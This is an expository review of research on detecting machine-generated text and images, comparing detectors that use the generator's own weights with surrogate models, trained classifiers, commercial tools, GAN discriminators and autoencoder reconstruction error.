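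The source model looks more valuable when it is compared with a poorer surrogate. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from five older models. It averaged 0.988 with the source, but only 0.852 with GPT-2-XL as the surrogate. They then tried a simplified version of the score that ignored the half of the tokens where GPT-2-XL was most confident. This raised the surrogate's average from 0.853 to 0.933 and left the source's at 0.987. Ignoring those tokens therefore closed more than half of the gap between the surrogate and the source. The same change made detection worse for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

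These near-perfect white-box scores are mainly of historical interest because they come from small, old models that continued the first 30 tokens of a human text without any instruction. People now mostly tell models what to write.

### The gain on current models

In October 2026, Wang, Rushing and colleagues published a more relevant comparison in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They prompted five recent open models to continue news and encyclopedia articles, write stories and answer questions. For most of the seven datasets, they collected 500 pairs of human and machine texts per model and trimmed each pair to equal length, usually about 200 tokens. They did not give the detectors the prompts.

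In the black-box tests, the detectors used probabilities from Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters. Detectors that needed a pair of models used its base and instruction-following versions. In the white-box tests, the detectors used the source model, paired with its base version where needed. The table shows the average AUROCs for text from OLMo-3.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Detector | Small Qwen model or pair | Source model |
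|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.515 | 0.913 |
| Binoculars | 0.521 | 0.924 |
| IRM | 0.658 | 0.952 |
| Average log-probability | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| Average entropy | 0.837 | 0.805 |
| Entropy fluctuation | 0.887 | 0.744 |

IRM (implicit reward model) is another detector that uses a base model as its baseline. Wang and colleagues' own method, the entropy-fluctuation score, tracks entropy from token to token, adds up how far each peak rises above the surrounding valleys, and divides the total by the text's overall entropy. They argue that people spread information fairly evenly, while models alternate between decision points and predictable stretches.

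The entropy-fluctuation score reaches 0.887 without the source model, and the best result with the source is 0.952. This gain of 0.065 is worth having because it cuts the share of human–machine pairs ranked in the wrong order from 11.3% to 4.8%. The gain is 0.40 for Binoculars alone, which is close to guessing with a small Qwen pair but detects well with the source. However, someone without the source can use the entropy-fluctuation score instead.

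Results are similar for the other generators. Wang and colleagues ran white-box tests on four of the five, since the largest had no base version available. On those four, the entropy-fluctuation score averages 0.869 without the source model, and IRM averages 0.922 with it.

Having the source also made the entropy-fluctuation score much worse and slightly lowered the result for average entropy. Both statistics depend only on how spread out a model's predictions are at each point, not on the probability the model assigns to the words in the text, so it isn't obvious that the generator should be the best model for computing them.

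#### Why the small pair failed

Instructions seem to be what broke Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. When OLMo-3.1-32B simply continued the human openings, Fast-DetectGPT with the small Qwen pair had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.515 when OLMo had instructions. Wang and colleagues traced the decline by splitting the baseline into two parts:

$$H(p_1, p_2) = H(p_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \| p_2)$$

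The baseline is the entropy of $p_1$'s predictions plus the disagreement between the two models. On most of the datasets, text written to instructions was about as surprising to the Qwen pair as other machine text, but its baseline was lower. Depending on the dataset, the baseline was lower mainly because $p_1$ was more confident or because the two models agreed more. A text has to be less surprising than its baseline to look machine-made, so the lower baseline made these texts resemble human ones.

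Using the source as $p_2$ restores the contrast. It gives its own text very high probabilities that its base version can't match.

#### Size, family or source?

The Qwen and OLMo conditions differ in more than access to the source. The detector's model grows from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and it also changes family, meaning a line of models from one developer. Wang and colleagues ran a further test that helps to separate these effects, scoring the same OLMo text with models of several sizes and families. The results for Binoculars were:

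| Model pair reading the text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.526 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.683 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.652 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.827 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (the source) | 0.924 |

Size does not explain the source model's advantage. The larger Qwen did no better than the smaller one, and the larger Gemma did slightly worse than the smaller one. Gemma 4 31B is about as large as the source and roughly as recent, but it scores 0.27 lower.

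However, the model family matters a great deal. Binoculars scores 0.827 with Falcon-7B, which is years older than OLMo and less than a quarter of its size. Binoculars normally uses Falcon, so choosing it requires no hindsight. Replacing the Qwen pair with the Falcon pair achieves about three-quarters of the improvement from 0.521 to 0.924, and using the source model adds the remaining 0.10.

The experiment can't show how much of that 0.10 requires the exact weights. A near-copy might have provided most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues did not, for example, have the smaller OLMo score the larger one's text, although both were among their generators.

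Using the source model made one detector worse. On text from Gemma 4 31B, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.693 with the small Qwen pair to 0.466 with Gemma itself, while Binoculars rose from 0.699 to 0.949. The cause is probably something about Gemma's probabilities, because Fast-DetectGPT also did very badly (0.230) when Gemma scored OLMo's text.

Having the source model didn't help with very short texts either. On answers to medical questions, which averaged about 33 tokens, the best white-box detector scored only 0.679. Average entropy under the small Qwen model scored 0.703, though that figure includes text from the fifth generator.

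### The missing prompt

The white-box tests above gave the detector the source model's weights but not its context. When a model follows an instruction $c$, it picks each token from $p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})$. A copy that sees only the finished text computes $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, so its probabilities differ from the ones that produced the text, even though the weights are identical.

Hans and colleagues illustrated the problem with a request to write about a capybara astronomer. Suppose the word "capybara" has a probability of 0.5 when the request is in the model's context and 0.00001 when it isn't. In a text of 100 tokens, this difference raises the average surprise by 0.11. Later mentions add less because the word has already appeared, but an instruction can also affect the tone, format and vocabulary of the whole text. These effects may look like the unpredictability of human writing when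 a copy scores the text without the prompt.

Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, measured how access to the prompt affects detection, using 200 human texts from a news collection and summaries by a Llama 2 chat model. They computed each detector's score with and without the prompt that had produced the summary, including the article to be summarised.

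| Detector | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The figures with the prompt overstate how well the detectors work, because only the machine texts had one. The detectors scored each machine summary after its source article but scored the human texts with nothing before them, and almost any summary is easier to predict right after the article it summarises. A fair test would also give the human texts a suitable prompt, since someone checking a student's work knows the assignment whether or not the student used a chatbot.

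The scores came from GPT-2-XL and, for Binoculars, a pair of Phi-1.5 models, so none of the detectors used the source model. The experiment therefore shows that prompts also affect detection with surrogate models, but it doesn't measure how much they affect detection with a copy of the source. The earlier test by Ardoin and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Without the prompt, perplexity under the generator itself did no better than chance.

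Some detectors depend so heavily on the prompt that having the source model's weights barely helps without it. LastDE++ compares a text with alternatives sampled from the model, while the simpler LastDE uses only the text's own probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' white-box tests, LastDE averaged 0.834 and LastDE++ 0.418. Without the prompt, the sampled alternatives differ from what the source would have written, so the comparison makes detection worse.

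A generic prompt can partly replace the missing original prompt. *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to run white-box detectors on proprietary models. When GPT-4 computed the probabilities, detection accuracy rose from 0.729 for the text alone to as much as 0.968 with a generic prompt before it. Accuracy with GPT-3.5 rose less, from 0.907 to 0.959, and two base models were less sensitive to the prompt. Chat models learn to write in response to requests, so text with nothing before it is an unusual input for them.

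*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) uses this sensitivity in a detector called EchoPrompt. The detector places a generic assistant introduction before the text, measures how much more probable the text becomes under an instruction-following model, and subtracts the corresponding change under the base version. The premise is that text written in reply to a prompt gains more probability from such an introduction than human text does. The introduction may recover the style of a chatbot's reply, but because it is generic, it can't make words specific to the original prompt's topic, such as "capybara", likely.

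### Making a surrogate imitate the source

Most people who want to detect text from a proprietary model can't run it, but they can collect examples of its output. Surrogate alignment uses these examples to bring another model's probabilities closer to the source model's.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, do this without changing the surrogate's weights. They first run the surrogate over a large collection of text from the source, or from a model like it. For each position, they store the surrogate's internal representation of the preceding text together with the token that came next. To examine a suspicious passage, they look up the stored contexts most similar to each point in it and see which tokens followed them. Closer matches count for more. The method then blends this evidence with the surrogate's own prediction:

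$$\hat{p}(v) = \lambda\, p_{\text{surrogate}}(v) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(v)$$

Suppose the surrogate gives the word "delve" a probability of 0.01, but the source used it after most of the similar contexts, giving a weighted vote of 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the blended probability is 0.405. The full method varies $\lambda$ from token to token, giving the surrogate's prediction more weight where the stored contexts match the current one poorly. Any detector that takes probabilities as input can use the blended ones.

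Wong and colleagues tested this on eight proprietary models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old. With a store of GPT-4's replies, the average AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.974 to 0.990, and that of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.893 to 0.954. But Fast-DetectGPT's surrogates also changed, from GPT-J and GPT-Neo to the Falcon pair, so alignment may account for only part of its gain.

The same caution applies to a rival method, DALD, which trains a Llama 2 surrogate further on GPT-4's text. It raised Fast-DetectGPT to 0.923 and lowered Binoculars to 0.866. However, it also replaced the two Falcon models that Binoculars normally uses, and the choice of surrogate alone can change scores considerably. In one of Wong and colleagues' tests, kNNProxy's average AUROC ranged from 0.836 to 0.953 depending only on which model they aligned.

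The method also probably doesn't work by imitating one particular source. Wong and colleagues detected text from Claude 3 Opus with an AUROC of 0.937 when they filled the store with Claude's text, and 0.975 when they filled it with GPT-4's. The stored Claude text may have come from a different version, and the two collections may have differed in other ways. Still, if the method depended on closely imitating the source, Claude's text should have worked better. The surrogate may instead be learning from the store what chatbots in general tend to write.

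The largest gains came on DetectRL, a harder benchmark that includes paraphrased and otherwise disguised machine text. Binoculars averaged 0.833 across text from four models, and kNNProxy raised this to 0.998. kNNProxy's stored examples came from the benchmark's own training set, so they included machine text from the same models and subjects as the test text. This makes it more like a trained classifier than a detector that works without such examples.

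When the store held text from only one of the four models and the test used the others, the improvement was smaller but still substantial. Wong and colleagues reported that the average F1 score rose from 0.737 to 0.906. F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-made. Claude's text remained the hardest to detect, with scores between 0.68 and 0.76.

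A separate store for each suspected model can also help identify which one wrote a text. Wong and colleagues built four aligned surrogates and attributed each text to the model whose surrogate gave it the highest probability. The attributions were correct 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These tests don't establish how close an aligned surrogate comes to the real source, because most of the sources were closed. *Glimpse* provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. It reconstructed GPT-4's predictions from the few top probabilities that OpenAI's interface used to return. With these approximate predictions, Fast-DetectGPT detected GPT-4's text with an AUROC of up to 0.972, only slightly higher than the 0.958 it reached with an aligned Falcon pair. But Binoculars reached 0.981 with the ordinary Falcon pair and no information about GPT-4.

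## When does a different model detect the text better?

OpenAI got the opposite result in the same year that Grover appeared. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained detectors for text from GPT-2, and RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT that learns by filling in words missing from a text. It isn't designed to generate text, and its architecture and way of dividing text into tokens differ from GPT-2's. Yet it recognised the output of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with about 95% accuracy, even though the larger of the two RoBERTa models they used had only 356 million.

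A copy of GPT-2 with no training as a detector was less accurate than a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. Solaiman and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 compute the total probability of each text and flagged texts above a threshold. When the generator had sampled from its 40 most likely tokens, this method was 83% to 85% accurate, while the simple classifier was 93% to 97% accurate. The copy's accuracy fell to 76% when they trained the generator further on Amazon reviews but kept the original GPT-2 as the detector. Total probability is a crude measure, and later methods such as DetectGPT made much better use of a copy.

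### Why did RoBERTa win where BERT had lost?

Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa benefited from using the context on both sides of a word, which a left-to-right generator can't do. But BERT also does this, and it was a worse detector than Grover models of similar size.

Better pretraining is a more promising explanation. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, describe RoBERTa as having BERT's architecture but ten times as much training data, larger batches and an improved training task. They trained both models to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones. RoBERTa was 96.8% accurate and BERT was 90.4% accurate. The models' AUROCs were much closer, at 0.999 and 0.995, so much of the difference in accuracy came from where the threshold fell.

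Training data may matter as much, and it probably did when Grover outperformed GPT-2 as a detector. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) lists 120 gigabytes of news for Grover and 40 gigabytes of general web text for GPT-2. GPT-2 had no such data advantage over RoBERTa, which was trained partly on a public imitation of GPT-2's web text. Solaiman and colleagues also describe work at Facebook in which detectors trained on one generator worked well on others of similar size with similar training data, but much less well when the data differed.

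A shortage of labelled examples seems less likely to explain Grover's win. Grover's detectors were trained on 5,000 machine-written articles, and an unrelated model might need more than that to learn a generator's patterns. But in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on only 500 human and 500 machine texts from the MIRAGE benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the benchmark's test set.

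The two results from 2019 are compatible if strong pretraining on the right kind of text helps a detector, rather than having the generator's exact weights.

### One detector for many generators

Grover's detector did worse on other models' text. For *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues had eight generators, including Grover and GPT-2, write their own versions of 1,066 news articles from the headlines. According to *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022), the Grover detector failed on text from generators other than Grover, while RoBERTa outperformed the existing detectors.

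Grover's developers had claimed only that Grover was best at detecting Grover, so this doesn't contradict them, though *A Benchmark Corpus* says it does. The test also put their detector at a disadvantage. Uchendu and colleagues had to use a version trained on 5,000 examples because the better one, trained on 100,000, wasn't public. Other results from the period were mixed. Solaiman and colleagues mention one study in which Grover recognised machine-written Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy, and another in which it missed nearly all the text from GPT-2 models trained on extremist writing.

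If nobody knows which model to suspect, the best detector may be one that works tolerably on all of them. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for one by testing 23 models as detectors of text from 15 generators. Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of human passages from a question-answering dataset and a collection of stories. The detectors used a version of the DetectGPT score.

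The best fully trained detector overall was OPT-125M, one of the smallest models in the test. Its AUROC averaged 0.07 lower than the generators' AUROC on their own text. It detected ChatGPT's text far better than larger models did. Its AUROC there was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for OPT-6.7B, a model from the same family with about fifty times as many parameters, and 0.45 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters.

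A worse language model can make a better detector because the score depends on a contrast between machine text and human text, and a large model reduces that contrast by predicting human text well. OPT-6.7B already gave human passages high scores, and text from most other generators scored about the same or lower. OPT-125M predicted the human passages less well, but it still gave high scores to machine text from models of its own size or larger, presumably because such text is full of common patterns that even a small model learns. It therefore treated text from many generators like its own.

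Stopping a model's training early had a similar effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested snapshots of several Pythia models, and the final snapshot of each was consistently the worst detector. Snapshots of Pythia-160M from roughly the first third of training came within 0.05 of self-detection on average, and they seemed to detect GPT-J's text better than GPT-J itself did.

This result applies when the generator is unknown. Someone who knew the generator and could run it would, on average, have done better using it as the detector. For text from OPT-6.7B, the model itself scored 0.91, its smaller relatives 0.87 to 0.89, and a small GPT-2 model 0.84.

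A small model is also not always the better surrogate. When Baidya and colleagues used perplexity to detect ChatGPT's answers, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.910 and the largest 0.892. On answers from Mistral-7B, an open model, the smallest scored 0.907 and the largest 0.931. In the tests on OLMo's text described earlier, the surrogate's family mattered much more than its size.

### What commercial detectors can do

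Several companies sell detectors that need no access to the generator, and these now work very well on ordinary machine text.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models, all since superseded, wrote a counterpart of similar content and length for each passage. The table gives error rates when a passage scoring above 0.5 counts as machine-made.

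| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |

Originality.ai's misses are mostly due to the threshold used. Its AUROCs were 0.98 or higher, and with the best threshold for each genre it missed less than 5% of any model's text. But Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the same passages they tested on, which makes every detector look more accurate than it would be on new text.

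They also tested a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, like the one that did so well in 2019. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and genre, but was mostly near 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written.

In 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a harder test with newer models. It collected 495 passages published before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. This gave 297 style imitations and 297 passages from plain requests.

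| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Style imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 out of 33. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on all imitations from 10% to 6%. Pangram raised no false alarms in 495 passages, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, or slightly higher because many of the passages share an author.

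A copy of Gemini might not have detected the imitations any better. Without the five sample passages, it would lack the part of the prompt that most affected the writing.

According to Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on labelled text, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text. Jabarian and Imas ran machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites machine text to sound human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low.

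### Keeping up with new generators

A trained classifier uses examples of the generator's output instead of a copy of the generator, and it may need new examples when the generator changes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how often this happens. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on different sets of rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

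Detectors trained and tested on the same model caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Four public detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, had no training on these abstracts, and each missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

Detectors trained on a company's earlier models could usually detect its next one. They caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor in the study. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family, at 3.8%. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards.

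Whether two models came from the same company was a poor predictor of whether a detector trained on one would transfer to the other. A detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. Vocabulary was a better predictor. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word and found that detection transferred worse when the difference was greater (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise reports good transfer within a group of related GPT models.

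Keeping examples from every model does not solve the problem completely. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but together the detectors also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them.

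Commercial detectors have also had trouble with new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that, after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram recognised only 34% of its output as wholly or partly machine-made, while remaining nearly perfect on older models. By June, Pangram caught all 99 of the plain GPT-5.5 passages in Epoch AI's test. Its developers had probably retrained it by then, although the two tests also used different texts.

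The same version of Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. That version was already in use in June 2026, before Muse-Glimmer came out in August. Pangram rarely made the more harmful error of flagging human writing, as it flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

Some detectors can adapt to a new model without thousands of new examples. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that represents each text as a point and compares it with the average human point and the average machine point. Recalculating the machine average from 25 samples of a new model's text considerably improved detection of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *Hitting a Moving Target* describes methods that need no new labels. They use the whole batch of texts being checked, on the principle that machine-written texts resemble one another.

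### Unfamiliar subjects

A change of subject can harm detection as much as a change of generator, and the errors are more likely to hurt human authors. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of the ten kinds of text in MAGE, a large benchmark, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. The average AUROC was 0.934, but RoBERTa gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-made.

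The AUROC did not show this because most machine texts scored even higher. With the threshold reset to allow 1% false alarms, the detector caught 59% of machine text on average, compared with 80% when its training had covered all ten kinds. Resetting the threshold also requires human-written examples of the new kind, which someone using a finished detector may not have.

Transfer between benchmarks was often worse. A RoBERTa detector trained on peer reviews of scientific papers caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 3.4% of the machine text in MAGE. Training on several benchmarks helped, but detectors still did far worse on a new benchmark than on familiar text. Training on ten labelled examples of each class from the new subject, with a method designed for quick adaptation, raised the average catch rate on MAGE only from 59% to 63%. Combining the adapted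 detector's scores with the original's raised it to 69%.

Probability-based detectors can do better here because they don't depend on training examples. Sandhan and colleagues compared Binoculars with a BERT classifier trained on RAID, a benchmark of text from 11 models. On RAID, BERT was 95% accurate and Binoculars was 83% accurate. On a collection of academic abstracts, BERT's accuracy fell to 77% and its false-alarm rate rose from 11.8% to 45.7%. Binoculars was 97% accurate on the abstracts, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

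Baidya and colleagues concluded that detectors have more trouble with new subjects than with new generators. Their RoBERTa detector, trained on ChatGPT's answers, recognised answers from five other models with AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 when the questions came from the same collection. Another classifier, DeBERTa, did little better than chance on a second collection, whichever model had written the answers. But the five models date from 2023 and 2024, close to the version of ChatGPT in the training data. Nakajima and Mizuno kept the subject fixed and still found that detection collapsed on text from GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Whether a new subject or a new generator causes more trouble therefore probably depends on how much the new generator's vocabulary differs from that of the model in the training data.

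### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives a copy and a trained classifier the same labelled examples and compares how well they detect a frontier model's text. The commercial tests don't include a copy. Solaiman and colleagues compared GPT-2 with RoBERTa at equal capacity, but both are tiny by current standards, and GPT-2's text was much cruder than that of current models.

The closest recent study is by Baidya and colleagues, who generated answers with Mistral-7B and then asked it whether a machine had written them. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.9998 for a RoBERTa classifier. They conclude that a model cannot reliably detect its own output. However, RoBERTa was trained on more than 11,000 of Mistral's answers, while Mistral had no training for the task and the study did not use its probabilities or activations. The wording of the question may also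 have lowered Mistral's score. In the same study, a Llama 2 model scored as low as 0.36 until the researchers reworded the question and corrected for the model's tendency to answer "no", after which it reached 0.81.

A fair test would train a copy of the generator and an unrelated model of the same size on identical examples, then compare how much machine text each detects at a 1% false-alarm rate. It should also include detectors that use the copy's probabilities and activations. Outsiders could run this test on a large open-weight model, but only the developer could run it on a closed model.

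How much a copy of the model helps would depend heavily on the text. On rewritten abstracts, a classifier trained on the right model's output already catches 99.9%, and anyone who can pay for access to the model can collect the training examples, so having the weights would add almost nothing. A copy could help more with style imitations, very short passages and unfamiliar subjects. It might also help in the first days after a release, when the developer already has the weights and everyone else is still collecting samples.

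## Does a generator's own machinery detect its images best?

An image generator has separate parts, and researchers can test each part as a detector. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one part is already a detector. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this design, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, meaning that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to counterfeiters and police, whose competition makes both better.

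### The detector inside a GAN

The discriminator tries to raise the following quantity, and the generator tries to lower it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate for image $x$, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ is the distribution of generated ones. Each image contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

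$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

$D^*$ equals $1/(1+\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the likelihood ratio, the image's probability under the generator divided by its probability in the real data. An ideal discriminator would therefore be the best possible test. If an image is three times as probable under the generator as in the real data, $D^*$ is 0.25. A discriminator also learns from real images, so it has information about the ratio's denominator that a copy of the generator lacks.

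As the generator improves, $p_g$ approaches $p_{\text{data}}$. If the two become equal, the ratio is 1 for every image and $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere, so neither the discriminator nor any other detector can do better than guessing.

Real GANs fall short of this. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that an actual discriminator only approximates the ideal one, using a finite set of examples. An output near 1/2 could mean that the images are perfect, or only that this discriminator can't find their flaws. Other detectors could often find flaws that the discriminator missed. Hsu, Lee and Zhuang (2018), in *Learning to Detect Fake Face Images in the Wild*, trained a separate classifier that caught 94.7% of the fake images from several GANs. A new classifier has an advantage over the discriminator because the generator was trained to fool the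 discriminator.

Discriminators have done poorly as detectors in practice, although the evidence is thin. *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues, 2021) found that they performed poorly on videos from unknown sources, even when several were combined. That result doesn't show how well a discriminator detects images from its own generator. However, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) mentions that StyleGAN3, a GAN known for realistic faces, was released with detectors built specifically for its images, which suggests that its discriminator was not good enough at detecting them.

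### Passing a picture through the generator again

Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, have no discriminator. Researchers instead run a suspicious picture through the generator, or part of it, and measure how much the picture changes, which is called the reconstruction error.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use the whole diffusion process:

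1. Run the process backwards, turning the picture into noise over 20 steps. They use a version of diffusion without randomness, in which each block of noise leads to exactly one picture.
2. Run the process forwards from that noise to produce a new picture.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two pictures at every pixel.
4. Give these differences to a classifier trained on examples from real and generated pictures.

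This takes more than two seconds per picture. Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, use a single denoising step and work on the compressed version of the picture. They encode the picture as a block of numbers $z_0$, mix in some known noise $\epsilon$, and have the diffusion model predict the noise. The error is

$$\left(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right)^2$$

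where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ determines how much of the picture remains at step $t$. They average this over four random draws of noise. The error was consistently larger for real pictures in a comparison of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated ones. A trained classifier then uses the errors to decide which parts of the picture deserve most weight. Computing the errors is eight times as fast as DIRE.

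Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, leave out the diffusion process altogether. They encode the picture, decode it, and measure the distance between the input and the output:

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\big)$$

The distance $d$ compares the two pictures' activations in an image-recognition network, which reflects human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The method needs no training. If the generator is unknown, the method computes the error with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest.

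### Why a generated picture changes less

Stable Diffusion produces a picture by decoding a compressed block $z$. The matching encoder recovers approximately the same $z$ from that picture, and the decoder then produces approximately the same picture again. Because the decoder starts from far fewer numbers than a picture contains, it can make only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. A photograph is almost certainly not one of them, so passing it through the encoder and decoder produces a similar picture that the decoder can make.

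Rounding works in much the same way. Suppose a decoder can produce only multiples of 10. A generated 40 comes back unchanged, while a photograph with the value 43 comes back as 40, an error of 3. A slightly different version of the decoder, which can produce only 1, 11, 21 and so on, returns 41 for both. The errors are now 1 for the generated image and 2 for the photograph, so the gap between them has shrunk from 3 to 1.

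The decoder works the same way whatever the user asked for, so AEROBLADE, unlike many text detectors, loses nothing when the prompt is missing.

But real pictures can also have small reconstruction errors. Ricker and colleagues found that plain areas, such as a single colour, are reconstructed accurately in any picture. Detailed areas provide more useful evidence. In *FIRE*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that diffusion models are worst at reproducing real pictures' mid-frequency detail, which lies between broad patches of colour and the finest edges and noise.

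### What the early scores were worth

DIRE's published results were nearly perfect, but Ricker and colleagues traced them to a difference in file formats. In the test files DIRE's developers released, the difference images were JPEGs for real pictures and PNGs for generated ones. JPEG discards some detail and PNG does not, so a classifier could learn to recognise the format. Ricker and colleagues saved both kinds as JPEGs and reran four of the released classifiers, one of them on two datasets. Accuracy fell from at least 99.6% to about 50% in all five tests.

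AEROBLADE did much better on the test in its own paper, which had 1,000 pictures from each of seven generators. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 96% to nearly 100% of the pictures, depending on the generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision (a threshold-free score on which guessing would get about 0.5 here) fell from 0.992 with the matching autoencoder to 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's and 0.543 with that of another generator, Kandinsky.

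Ricker and colleagues also tried adding back some diffusion steps, using the matching weights. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more made detection worse. The autoencoder may therefore be the part of the generator that helps most, and developers often reuse it. Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin (2024) report in *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same encoder and decoder, and that versions 2 and 2.1 share another decoder. A match can identify the decoder, but not which of the models that share it made the picture.

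### The exact decoder and its near-copies

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether the exact weights matter. It uses Synthbuster, which contains 1,000 images from each of nine generators, each made from a prompt describing a corresponding photograph. The files are uncompressed or losslessly compressed, so, unlike with DIRE, the format doesn't reveal which images are generated.

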